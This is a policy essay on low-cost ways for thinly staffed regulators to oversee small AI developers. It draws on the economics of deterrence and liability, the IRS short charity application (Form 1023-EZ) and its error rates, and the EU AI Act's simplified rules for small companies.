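# Oversight of Small AI Developers by Regulators with Few Staff

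## Small developers, small regulators and three low-cost methods of supervision

Many public agencies supervise far more firms than their staff could visit. A factory inspectorate or a charity regulator may have a few dozen officers for many thousands of organisations, most of them small, so it relies on methods cheaper than inspection. It asks firms to declare on a short form that they meet the rules, waits for complaints, or leaves the checking to an outside body. A low-cost regime is supervision that uses these methods in place of routine visits by the regulator.

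Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can put a regulator with few staff in the same position towards small companies and laboratories that build AI systems, and the older methods are the obvious ones to try. They suit firms whose failings people nearby can see, such as a locked fire exit or unpaid wages. Some failures of AI systems are also visible nearby, but the methods may not work for those that happen far from the developer, years later, or in a form that nobody can trace back.

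### Which developers are small

A small AI developer is a company, laboratory or individual that builds or modifies AI models or systems and has little or no dedicated compliance staff. The description covers organisations with almost nothing else in common. One might be a start-up that sells employers a tool for sorting job applications. Another is a university laboratory that trains a model and releases it with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. A third has raised a great deal of money from investors, spends most of it on training and has sold almost nothing so far. Invented figures for the three might look like this, with training compute counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single calculations of which training consists):

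| Developer | Staff | Yearly revenue | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling a hiring tool | 15 | 3 million euros | 10^20 FLOP |
| University laboratory releasing a model | 6 | none | 10^22 FLOP |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product yet | 60 | 200,000 euros | 10^25 FLOP |

The three rank in a different order in each column. The well-funded laboratory has the most staff, unless a law counts everyone the six researchers' university employs. The start-up has the most revenue but used the least compute, because it only adjusted a model that another company had trained. Staff numbers roughly indicate who can cope with paperwork. Revenue indicates what a firm can pay, and perhaps how many customers it has. Compute gives some idea of what a model may be able to do, before anybody has used it. None of these measures how many people a system affects. A company with fifteen employees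 can sell a tool that sorts half a million applications a year.

Laws measure company size differently. The European Union sorts companies by staff and by turnover or balance sheet, while American states that regulate the most capable models also look at training compute. Bradford's *Does Size Matter*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, argues that the right measure is usually the quantity that makes the rule's benefit grow, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount of pollutant discharged for a pollution rule. If the regulator cannot easily measure that quantity, it can use a proxy such as sales, provided the two are closely correlated. It is hard to find such a proxy for AI developers. Revenue may track the reach of the hiring tool fairly well, but it has no connection with how many people download a free model or what they do with it.

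### Three ways to do without inspectors

In a simplified filing, a small firm declares that it meets the rules and sends little or no evidence. The regulator saves the time it would spend reading evidence, and a clerk or a computer can process the form. The regulator also gets a list of the firms in the industry, which it may not already have if the industry is new. It can use each firm's signed statement against the firm later, but the filing does not show whether the statement is true.

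Complaint review begins when someone outside the regulator reports a problem. It saves inspectors the work of searching, because workers, customers, neighbours and competitors notice problems in their daily lives, and inspectors follow up only on what they report.

An outside assessor is a private or separate public body that checks firms in the regulator's place or on its behalf. The regulator makes fewer visits and need not employ people who can examine every kind of product. Often the firm pays the assessor. The regulator still has to find out whether assessors do their job well, and an assessor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Small firms may also benefit. Bradford mentions standardised pension plans that outside specialists sold to small American employers. The employers paid less than they would have for their own plans because the specialists spread the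 cost of design over many clients.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. The paper is about how the United States Congress oversees government agencies, but the distinction applies reasonably well to how agencies oversee firms. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* describes police patrols as centralised, active, direct and costly. The overseer reads documents, commissions studies, makes field observations and holds hearings. A fire alarm is a system that enables citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring. Setting one up takes some work, because people need access to information, standing to challenge a decision in court, and help in acting together.

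On this account, legislators prefer alarms because outsiders bear the cost and because the cases that reach legislators are the ones their constituents care about. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore did not see a shortage of patrols as neglect. The second reason is weaker for a regulator of firms, since constituents can care only about problems they have noticed. Brookings (2016) also describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does when something has gone really wrong, so a regulator that waits for the alarm accepts that some of the damage comes first.

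### What a fine can do

The usual economic account of deterrence treats a firm as a calculator. It complies with a duty if the cost of complying, c, is no more than the fine it expects to pay otherwise:

c ≤ p × F

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and F is the fine. In an invented example, a regulator has two inspectors who together make 100 visits a year among 5,000 firms, choosing at random and always finding any violation. Then p is 2%. If the duty costs a firm 60,000 euros a year, the fine has to reach 3 million euros before compliance pays. But a firm with 1 million euros in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is at most 2% of 1 million, or 20,000 euros, a third of what the duty costs. Raising the fine above 1 million euros does not increase this firm's expected loss. The regulator would have to raise p to 6%, which at the same pace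 means 300 visits a year and six inspectors.

Complaints can raise p without new staff. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 firms break the rule, that people report all of them, and that the inspectors use their 100 visits only on reported firms. A violator's chance of a visit is now 20%, and the firm with 1 million in assets faces an expected loss of 200,000 euros. If 2,000 firms break the rule, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to 50,000 euros, so violation is profitable again. The same two inspectors can therefore keep a mostly compliant industry compliant, but may be unable to restore compliance once violations are widespread. If nobody outside the firm can see the violation, there are no complaints and p returns to 2%.

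The other methods affect different parts of the formula. A simplified filing reduces c, the cost of the duty, but raises p only if the regulator checks a sample. An outside assessor visits every firm, so p becomes the chance that the assessor finds the problem and reports it.

The limit on what a poor firm can lose affects lawsuits as much as fines. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings $30,000. Such a party takes too little care, and it also enters risky lines of business that it would avoid if it had to bear the whole loss. Insurance does not reliably solve this problem. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 that the party would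 never have paid anyway, so it may reasonably decline to buy it.

Shavell's model also compares two legal rules whose effects can differ for small firms. Under strict liability an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a precaution costs 10,000 euros and cuts the chance of a 100,000-euro accident from 20% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents 15,000 euros of expected harm. A firm with 60,000 euros in assets will skip it under strict liability, because it reduces the firm's expected payment by only 9,000 euros. Under negligence the same firm will take the precaution, because doing so frees it from liability and saves it 12,000 euros in expected payments. A firm with 40,000 euros in assets will skip the precaution under either rule.

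A fine for breaking a specific duty resembles the negligence rule in this respect, because a firm that complies owes nothing. Where firms are poor, that favours setting clear duties over making firms pay for damage. But setting and enforcing duties requires more information. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out how much care the injurer should have taken and how much it took. For a new kind of AI system, the right level of care may be an open research question.

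### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A government could also leave small developers to the courts instead of supervising them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and safety regulation beforehand.

Knowledge comes first on his list. If firms understand their own risks better than the authority does, that is an argument for making them pay for harm and letting them decide how to prevent it. A developer usually does know more about its model than a regulator with two inspectors, but it may know little about how other people will use the model, which makes its advantage smaller than it seems.

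The next consideration is whether the party could pay in full for the harm. If it could not, liability deters too little, which strengthens the case for rules in advance. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that small firms tend to have less reputation to lose. Kaplow also notes the irony that inability to pay is a standard justification for regulation, yet the firms to which it applies most strongly are often exempt.

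The party may also never face a suit. Victims may not know who harmed them. A job applicant rejected by software, for example, may not know that there is anyone to sue. Or the harm may be spread over so many people that none of them finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Either problem weakens the incentive in the same way as a low p in the deterrence formula.

Administrative cost, the last of the four considerations, mostly favors liability. Courts spend money on accidents that reach them, while a regulator spends money on every firm it supervises, including the careful ones. Low-cost regimes try to reduce this advantage of liability.

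Shavell thinks that actual practice broadly fits the four considerations. Societies leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate serious hazards to health or the environment directly. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge of the risk, and liability falls short because the firm may escape suit or be unable to pay. For small AI developers, the second and third considerations seem to weigh most heavily. Both favour some supervision before harm occurs, but they do not settle how much supervision a firm with fifteen employees should have to bear.

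### When it pays to exempt a firm

The standard argument for sparing small firms rests on fixed compliance cost, the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not shrink with the size of the firm. Somebody has to read the law and set up the records whether the firm has five customers or five thousand. Gourio and Roys (2014) state the rationale in a sentence: for small firms the cost of compliance is too high relative to sales. Bradford turns it into a formula. Let K be the fixed cost, v the variable cost per unit of size, b the benefit of the rule per unit of size, and s the size of the firm. Regulating the firm costs K + v × s and brings a benefit of b × s, so it does more harm than good if

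s < K / (b − v)

With invented values of K = 100,000 euros, b = 0.05 and v = 0.01 per euro of revenue, the threshold is 2.5 million euros in revenue. Regulating a firm with revenue of 1 million euros would cost 110,000 euros and bring a benefit of 50,000 euros. For a firm with revenue of 5 million euros, the cost would be 150,000 euros and the benefit 250,000 euros.

The evidence for a large K is reasonably good. Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. He warns against relying on any single study of this kind, and notes that the true difference may be larger than measured, because many small firms already had exemptions when researchers measured it.

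Suppose a short form reduces the fixed cost to 20,000 euros and, because it is less thorough, the benefit to 0.02 per euro of revenue. The exemption line then drops to 1 million euros. The short form is also better than the full rule for revenues up to 4 million. At 3 million, for instance, it yields a net benefit of 40,000 euros, compared with 20,000 under the full rule. This economic case for simplified filing depends on the short form still producing a benefit. If firms fill it in and change nothing, b is zero and the 20,000 euros is wasted.

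Exemptions also have costs. The regulator must enforce the threshold, and firms must find out whether they are exempt. Bradford counts these costs against the exemption, which lowers the threshold and in some cases eliminates the exemption.

A more serious problem is the assumption that benefit grows with size from zero. The legal scholar Richard Pierce claims that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption would still be efficient, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm does, while the fixed cost stays the same. That holds if s measures the harmful activity itself, but it can fail badly if s is revenue. The university laboratory in the table has no revenue, so the formula exempts it whatever it releases. Yet if a release carried an expected harm of 1 million euros,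 and a safety check costing 100,000 euros would halve that harm, the check would be worth 500,000 euros, five times its cost.

Kaplow raises a different objection, that firms change their behavior in response to the threshold. In his model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and unregulated output does more harm per unit. Some firms that would otherwise have grown stop just below the threshold, and harmful business moves to exempt firms. He cites studies finding that American companies stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting, and that a shift of production to small, rarely inspected plants contributed to worse air quality. A developer could similarly end a training run just short of a compute threshold.

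In Kaplow's model, a costlier rule also does not necessarily justify a more generous exemption. A costly rule makes firms produce less and drives out the least productive ones, and where each unit of output does harm, some of that reduction is a gain. How far this applies to AI is debatable, because the model leaves out benefits that small developers may produce and others enjoy for free. Still, the model implies that a high fixed cost is not enough on its own to justify an exemption.

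### Where harm falls and who can see it

All of these calculations depend on two easily confused properties of a harm, its locality and its observability. A harm is local if it falls on people near the firm or on its customers and workers, and non-local if it falls on people who are outside the regulator's territory or have no dealings with the firm. A harm is observable if the people exposed can detect it, or the risk of it, and trace it to its source in time to report it.

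A bakery that stacks flour sacks in front of its fire exit creates a local and observable risk. Every employee walks past the sacks, and any of them can telephone the inspectorate. Asbestos dust in a workshop is also a local risk, but it is hard to observe because the workers who breathe it may feel nothing for decades, by which time the firm may be gone. When a dye works turns a river red, the villages downstream can see the harm. If they are across a border, however, the harm is non-local, and they complain to a regulator that has no power over the works, while the regulator that does have power receives no complaints from its own residents. A repair shop that lets old refrigerant escape causes harm that is both non-local and hard to observe. The refrigerant contributes slightly to the thinning of the ozone layer over everyone, and no one could trace a sunburn to that shop.

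Complaint review works on its own only in the bakery case. The two dimensions need different remedies. A regulator with wider territory, or an agreement between neighbouring regulators, can deal with the red river, because the witnesses exist and only need somewhere to report. Neither would help with the asbestos, because somebody has to go in and measure the dust. If the regulator has no staff to do that, it has to rely on an outside assessor or a filing that contains actual measurements.

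AI systems can produce any of the four. A customer who gets plainly wrong information from a shop's chatbot can complain to the shop's own regulator. An applicant rejected by a start-up's tool may live in the same street as the start-up but have no way to find out that the tool ranks people like her too low. When someone abroad uses an open-weights model to write fraudulent messages, the victims may know they have lost money but not which model wrote the messages, or whether a model wrote them at all.

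## The short application form for American charities

Small charities in the United States have been able to apply for tax exemption on a short form since July 2014, and two official watchdogs have since tested how reliable their declarations are. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, decides which organisations qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Those that do generally pay no federal income tax, and their donors can deduct what they give. Until 2014 every applicant filled in the 26-page Form 1023 and attached its founding documents. The IRS could not keep up with the applications. In *Streamlining the 1023*, Lough (2022), who headed the IRS division responsible for them, puts the backlog in fiscal year 2014 at more than 75,000, some of which had waited over a year for a reviewer.

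The new Form 1023-EZ was three pages long. An organisation may use it if its gross receipts have not exceeded $50,000 in any of the past three years, if it does not expect them to in the next three, and if its assets are worth no more than $250,000. Churches, schools, hospitals and limited liability companies (LLCs) must use the long form whatever their size. At the launch, O'Bannon reported that as many as 70% of applicants would qualify for the short form.

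The form consists mainly of checkboxes. The applicant attests, under penalties of perjury, that it meets the legal requirements, including those for its founding documents, but it does not send the documents. In the original version, it also did not describe its activities or finances. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that speaks for taxpayers, had proposed a shorter form in 2011 but thought this one went too far. Its *Form 1023-EZ*, a summary of its 2015 findings, objects that applicants merely "attest, rather than demonstrate" that they qualify. With only an attestation, the regulator must decide whether to believe the applicant without material from which to reach its own conclusion.

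A tax examiner checks the applicant's name, tax number, fee and answers against IRS records and a sanctions list, without contacting the applicant or searching the internet. If nothing looks wrong, the examiner approves the application. A computer randomly picks about 3% of applications to go instead to a specialist, who asks for the founding documents, a full description of activities, a schedule of income and spending, and details of any dealings with donors.

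Waiting times fell sharply at first. According to the IRS's *Form 1023-EZ Update Report*, which covers the first two years, a short application took 14 days on average and a long one took 97. Staff spent half an hour on each short application, and the IRS moved 31 reviewers to auditing existing charities. It approved 94% of the applications it closed and formally denied five out of 87,157.

The latest detailed figures come from *More Information Is Needed to Make Informed Decisions on Streamlined Applications* (2022), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS. In fiscal years 2018 to 2021, the IRS approved 87% of 248,832 short applications and 95% of 106,218 long ones. The rate for short applications was lower largely because the IRS sent back about 11% of them as incomplete. It denied fewer than 1% of either kind. By 2021, the average wait had grown to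 94 days for the short form and 138 for the long one, which IRS managers attributed to the pandemic, a computer outage and a surge in applications.

### Reading the articles of incorporation

To qualify, an organisation must pass two tests. The operational test covers what it does with its time and money. The organizational test covers its founding document, which for a corporation is its articles of incorporation. The articles must limit the organisation to charitable or other exempt purposes, and they should ensure that its assets go to such a purpose if it closes, usually through a dissolution clause. An applicant without adequate provisions fails the organizational test, however good its work is.

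Anyone can check this part of the declaration for corporations in the twenty states that publish articles of incorporation online for free. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Problem of the IRS's Own Making* explains that its researchers drew representative samples of corporations in those states that the IRS had approved on the short form, then read their articles for the two clauses. The share that failed was 37% in 2015, 26% in 2016 and 42% in 2017. It was 46% in 2019, or 159 of 347 organisations, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve*. The 2019 estimate has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the rise from 2017 could be chance. The samples also exclude trusts, unincorporated associations and corporations in states that do not publish articles for free.

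The IRS's own reviews found fewer failures, but still many. Accounting Today's *Many tax-exempt charities don't meet IRS requirements* reports a 25% failure rate among applications that specialists reviewed before approval. The Inspector General cites an internal IRS study that found inadequate documents for 18% of the organisations it examined from the form's first six months, and later audits that found problems in 16%. Even at 16%, about one approved organisation in six had attested to something that its own articles did not support.

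### Drafting mistakes and private benefit

ThinkAdvisor reports that 30% of the 408 organisations in the 2015 sample had no acceptable purpose clause and 23% had no adequate provision for dissolution. Many of these were probably drafting mistakes, since wording that is almost right does not satisfy the rule. Alexander Reid, a tax lawyer interviewed in *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify* (Stokeld, 2020), thought most people could not meet the technical requirements without a specialised lawyer. He worried that small groups would one day face heavy penalties over a defect in their paperwork.

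Before 2014 the IRS caught such mistakes during the application. It asked the applicant to amend its articles and approved the application once they were amended, which is partly why it had always denied so few. The short form removed this step, so applicants no longer learned that their articles needed changing. A large share of the 46% that failed would have qualified after changing a sentence or two, though nobody has measured how large, so the failure rate is not a measure of how many organisations were shams.

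Reading the articles would have exposed four other failures that were worse than clumsy drafting. One organisation's articles said its assets would go to a named individual when it closed. Another's only stated purpose was to give financial help to family members with mental illness, which is a private benefit. A third existed to run a farmers' market, which the IRS's own guidance treats as serving the vendors who sell there. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Exempt Organizations* also describes a corporation that its state had already dissolved when it applied.

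Some of the organisations soon lost their exemption because they did not file annual notices. A small charity has to send the IRS a short electronic notice each year, and it loses its exemption automatically if it misses three years in a row. By May 2018, about a third of the roughly 15,000 organisations that the IRS approved on the short form in 2014 had lost their exemption this way. The rule removes dormant groups at almost no cost, but a group with defective articles keeps its exemption as long as it sends the notice. The Taxpayer Advocate Service also pointed out that a group that loses its exemption may close and distribute its assets without accounting for them to anyone.

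### A mission statement in 255 characters

In January 2018, after an order from the Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS added a box in which applicants describe their mission or main activities in at most 255 characters. The Advocate expected the error rate to fall, but the 2019 sample had the highest error rate of the four. The box had no visible effect, although without a comparison group this does not prove it was useless.

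Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Form 1023-EZ Now Elicits Additional Information* describes an informal check in September 2018 that suggests why. Staff used an IRS spreadsheet of the 15,351 short applications approved from April to June of that year. They searched it for the word "farmer" and picked the first ten organisations that seemed to run farmers' markets. Nine were corporations, four of them in states that publish articles of incorporation, and three of those four failed the organizational test. The spreadsheet also contained 21 organisations with "LLC" in their names and at least 18 apparent churches, none of which should have used the form. The sample was not representative, and a few dozen mistakes is a small number among 15,000 approvals. But examiners should have spotted these mistakes from the new box or the organisation's name, so they had either not read the applications closely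 or not acted on what they read.

### Invented charities

The Inspector General tested the process by submitting short-form applications for five made-up charities. The IRS approved the four that claimed qualifying purposes and added them to the public list that donors consult. It stopped the fifth, whose stated mission was plainly ineligible, and asked for more documents. The examiners could therefore catch an ineligible purpose only if the applicant disclosed it.

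A criminal case from the same period shows how someone could use this. The New York Times' *IRS failed to catch nonprofit tax fraud* (2022) reported that a Staten Island man previously convicted of stock fraud had obtained IRS approval for 76 nonprofits, many with names close to those of famous charities. Brooklyn prosecutors charged him in May 2022 with stealing about $152,000 in donations through 23 of them, and he pleaded not guilty. Most of the money came through websites that let donors choose among IRS-approved charities, so the donors were relying on approvals that the IRS had granted by relying on the applicant's word.

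The IRS approved 56 of the man's applications on the short form in two years, but it had approved another 20 before he switched to that form, so the short form was not the only weakness. The real American Cancer Society had also warned the IRS that he was running a fraud, and the IRS went on approving his applications. Donors who think their money went to cancer patients have no reason to complain, so a warning from a charity competing for the same donations was about the best the IRS could have hoped for.

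### The IRS's defence

The IRS has answered its critics mainly by pointing to the burden on small applicants. In its replies to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of Taxpayers That Obtained Recognition as IRC § 501(c)(3) Organizations*, it says reviewing documents and narratives would undo most of the form's savings.

The IRS probably had enough staff at least to check applicants' articles of incorporation. All fifty states generally require nonprofit corporations to file articles, so most applicants already have a copy. Researchers at the Taxpayer Advocate Service needed five minutes or less to check a set of articles in more than 90% of cases. The IRS closed roughly 68,000 short applications in fiscal year 2021, and at five minutes each the reading would take about 5,600 hours, or three full-time employees. The Service estimated that reviewing a file and requesting amendments would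 take about an hour. If 46% of applicants needed that, the work would occupy another 17 people. The rough total of 20 leaves out the handling of attachments, but it is well below the 31 reviewers whom the IRS moved elsewhere. The burden would be greater for applicants than for the IRS, since waiting for amended articles used to add weeks.

The IRS also argues that small organisations account for little of the overall compliance problem. This is plausible in terms of money, given the $50,000 limit on receipts. But applicants also declare their own size, and random reviews in the first two years found that about 130 of some 2,300 applicants had, or expected, receipts above the limit. The limit also applies only when a charity applies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Some Charities Misuse IRS Short Registration Form, Chronicle Data Suggests* notes that no federal rule makes a charity supply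 all of the missing documents later, however large it grows.

A better argument is that founding documents do not reveal how an organisation will behave, and that people can lie on a long form as easily as on a short one. The 20 earlier approvals in the Staten Island case support this. To a degree, so does a consultant's 2018 review, which found no evidence that making short-form applicants use the long form would lower the approval rate. The Inspector General replies that about three in ten applicants whom specialists reviewed did not gain approval, compared with one in ten other applicants. That comparison exaggerates the number of unqualified applicants, because many of the three in ten had used the wrong form or never answered the specialist's letter. When short-form applicants whom the IRS had rejected in the first two years applied again, mostly on the same form, 89% gained approval.

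The last part of the defence is that audits catch what the application misses. Lough reported that 75% of audits of short-form charities ended without any change, compared with 67% for long-form charities. The Inspector General's figures were 34% and 40%, which reverses the order. The figures differ because Lough counted written warnings as "no change", and 41% of short-form audits ended in a warning, compared with 27% of long-form audits. The warnings mostly concerned matters that might cause trouble later, so either count is defensible, but Lough's does not show that short-form charities comply better.

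The IRS completed only 1,328 audits from 2018 to 2021, equal to 0.6% of the short applications it approved in those years. In the deterrence formula, that puts the chance of detection well below 1%. Only 4% of audits of short-form charities led to loss of exemption, and the IRS generally does not revoke exemption over defective articles that the charity can amend.

Random checks of this size are much better at measuring a problem than at stopping it. Suppose 50,000 organisations apply in a year and a quarter have defective articles. A 3% sample gives a good estimate of the defect rate, but it catches only about 375 of the 12,500 defective applications. To reduce the rest, the agency has to use the results to change the form or the review. Using a sample to measure a problem can even conflict with using it to correct the cases it finds. According to *IRS Publishes Highlights of Its Study of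 Charities 1985–2010*, the IRS apparently did not follow up on the 149 organisations that had failed in the Advocate's 2015 study, because it thought doing so would taint the sample for its own audits.

The IRS softened its position in 2022. Lough wrote that the agency would consider asking for founding documents, and a month later it agreed with the Inspector General to assess whether this was feasible, but refused to ask for a longer description of activities. The procedure has changed little since. *Processing Form 1023-EZ* (2026), the manual that IRS examiners follow, keeps the $50,000 and $250,000 limits and the random sample, and adds instructions for applications with possibly fabricated tax numbers. In July 2026, the accounting firm Wiss wrote in *Form 1023 vs. 1023-EZ* (2026) that the short form still gave the IRS less information at the time of approval than the full form, and cost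 $275 to file instead of $600.

### Why outsiders could find the errors

The Advocate's researchers did not need the power to inspect charities, which they lacked, because they could check applicants' claims against public records. Each applicant had made a specific claim about its articles of incorporation, which were already on file with another authority, and in 20 states anyone could read them. The method did not work where a state did not publish articles, as was the case for five of the nine farmers' market corporations.

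It also covered only the organizational test. No registry holds a document that shows whether a charity spends its money on charity, so nobody has a comparable error rate for the operational test, which matters more to donors. The only evidence on that test is a few audits and the cases prosecutors happen to find. A short form for AI developers, such as the EU's simplified documentation form, has the same limit, because an outsider can check a statement about a model only with a record of the model, or access to it, that does not depend on the developer's word.

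## The EU AI Act's simplified rules for small companies

The European Union's 2024 AI Act provides a short form for small companies, but it requires more of them than the IRS requires of small charities. A small company with a high-risk AI system must still test the system, assess its risks and record the results, though the form lets it record them more briefly. But in most cases, nobody outside the company reads these records before the product goes on sale.

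The Act bans a few uses of AI and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products such as medical devices or systems for listed uses in fields such as employment and education. The provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, has more duties than the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

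That text dates from July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and extended some reliefs for small companies to larger ones. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt.

### Who counts as small

The Act uses the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which dates from 2003. The Omnibus adds small mid-caps (SMCs), companies that have outgrown that definition but stay within the limits that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. A company must be under the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits:

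| Category | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 10 | up to 2 million euros | up to 2 million euros |
| Small | under 50 | up to 10 million euros | up to 10 million euros |
| Medium | under 250 | up to 50 million euros | up to 43 million euros |
| Small mid-cap | under 750 | up to 150 million euros | up to 129 million euros |

When a start-up calculates its size, it usually has to include the staff and revenue of a company that controls it, and a share of the staff and revenue of a company that owns a quarter or more of it. Venture capital funds and some other investors do not count.

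The European Parliament and Council created the new category because companies that outgrew the SME definition suddenly faced the rules for large companies, though they had much the same difficulties with paperwork as before. Kaplow's model predicts that some firms will stop growing just below a size at which requirements increase like this. The Omnibus makes the increase at 250 employees smaller and adds another at 750.

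### What becomes lighter

A provider must draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system (Article 11). An annex lists the contents, including a description of the system, an account of how the company developed and tested it, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. SMEs and SMCs may simplify this information, using a form that the Commission, the EU's executive, must draw up. The simplified documentation must still show that the system complies. The Commission has had the task of drawing up the form since 2024, and the Omnibus repeats it without a deadline, although it gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

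A provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for running the work (Article 17). The Act lists thirteen elements, from design control to a plan of who is responsible for what. A company should carry them out in proportion to its size, but it must keep "the degree of rigour" that compliance requires. Article 63 lets some companies fulfil certain elements in a simplified way, following guidelines that the Commission must write. Until 2026 only microenterprises had this option, but now all SMEs without partner or linked companies have it. SMCs do not.

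In a regulatory sandbox (Article 57), a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before launch, following an agreed plan. Each member state must have a sandbox running, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original date. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, note that Spain already has one, and list guidance from the authority and freedom from fines among the benefits. But each company in a sandbox takes up a good deal of officials' time, so an authority with few staff can admit only a few.

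Under Article 62, SMEs have priority in national sandboxes and pay lower fees when an outside assessor examines their system. The Omnibus did not change that article, so SMCs get neither benefit. The priority access that Orrick lists among the gains for SMCs applies only to a sandbox that the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, may set up. Few small companies have systems that qualify for that sandbox, which is for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and for systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

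The largest reduction is in fines (Article 99). A large company that breaks the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME the limit is whichever is lower, and the European Parliament and Council have now extended that rule to SMCs. A company with a turnover of 1.5 million euros can therefore be fined at most 45,000 euros instead of 15 million. The maximum for giving an authority false information, 7.5 million euros or 1%, follows the same rule. For banned practices the maximum is 35 million euros or 7%, and only SMEs, not SMCs, get the lower limit.

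This greatly reduces F, the fine in the deterrence formula. If an authority detects 2% of violations, a fine of 45,000 euros has an expected value of 900 euros, which is less than almost any serious test would cost. Many companies of this size could pay a much larger fine. An authority can also order a company to withdraw its system from the market, which may be the greater threat to a company with a single product.

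### A 12-person provider of CV-screening software

A hypothetical company with 12 employees and a turnover of 1.5 million euros sells employers software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It built the software on a larger developer's language model. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. A provider can avoid this category if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics, which this software does when it ranks applicants.

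Before the first sale, the company has to:

- identify the risks to applicants' rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the software against measures that it has fixed in advance;
- examine its training and test data for bias and correct what it finds;
- build in automatic logs and a way for recruiters to override the ranking;
- write instructions that state the software's accuracy and known limitations;
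- set up the quality management system and complete the technical documentation.

After the sale, the small company must monitor the software, report serious incidents, and repair or withdraw the product if it stops complying. A company with 5,000 employees would have the same duties, but the small company can write shorter procedures and use the simplified form. Because it has more than nine employees, it could not use Article 63 without the Omnibus.

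Testing for bias may be the hardest task on the list. To find out whether the software ranks people of some ethnic origin too low, the company must know the origin of the people in its test data, and data protection law generally forbids the use of such information. The Act allows it for this purpose only if other data, such as synthetic records, would be inadequate. The company may not pass the information on and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. An authority that asks about the test two years later may therefore find a report but not the data behind it.

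The company also depends on the language model's developer for information about the model. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaching this duty. This could help a customer with little negotiating power more than a shorter form would.

For employment and most of the other listed uses, Article 43 then requires the company to assess itself through internal control, which means checking its own procedures and documentation. The company signs a declaration of conformity and gives the product the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets the rules. This process does not involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated under EU law to test and certify products.

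Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside assessment. A provider of such a system can do the assessment itself if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, it has to hire a notified body. The standards are late, and a small face-recognition company may have to pay for an outside assessment only because they are unfinished. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, such as employment. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces.

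All these duties apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original date. For software already on the market by then, they apply only once the company significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes, but avoiding them may be hard for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

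### What an authority would see

Before launch, the company registers itself and the software in an EU database that is largely open to the public. The entry describes the software's purpose and, in basic terms, the data it uses and how it works. It also includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Authorities must request any further information. The company must keep its documentation available for ten years, and each member state decides how it remains available if the company goes bankrupt. The company must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

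Everything in the EU database comes from the provider, so it contains no independent record like the state registries that exposed the errors in American charities' declarations. An employer that has bought the software could compare the accuracy stated in the instructions with its own results, but a rejected applicant could not.

Providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk, although it serves a listed use, must also register. The Omnibus removed from their entry the list of countries where they sell the system and a short summary of their reasons for that conclusion. The public can still see which exception a provider relies on, but no longer sees the reasons, which were the part of the claim that outsiders could most easily have examined. An authority can request the full reasoning.

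Whether an authority asks for anything depends partly on how many staff it has, and the Act sets no minimum. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time posts for supervision, depending on what the country already had. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

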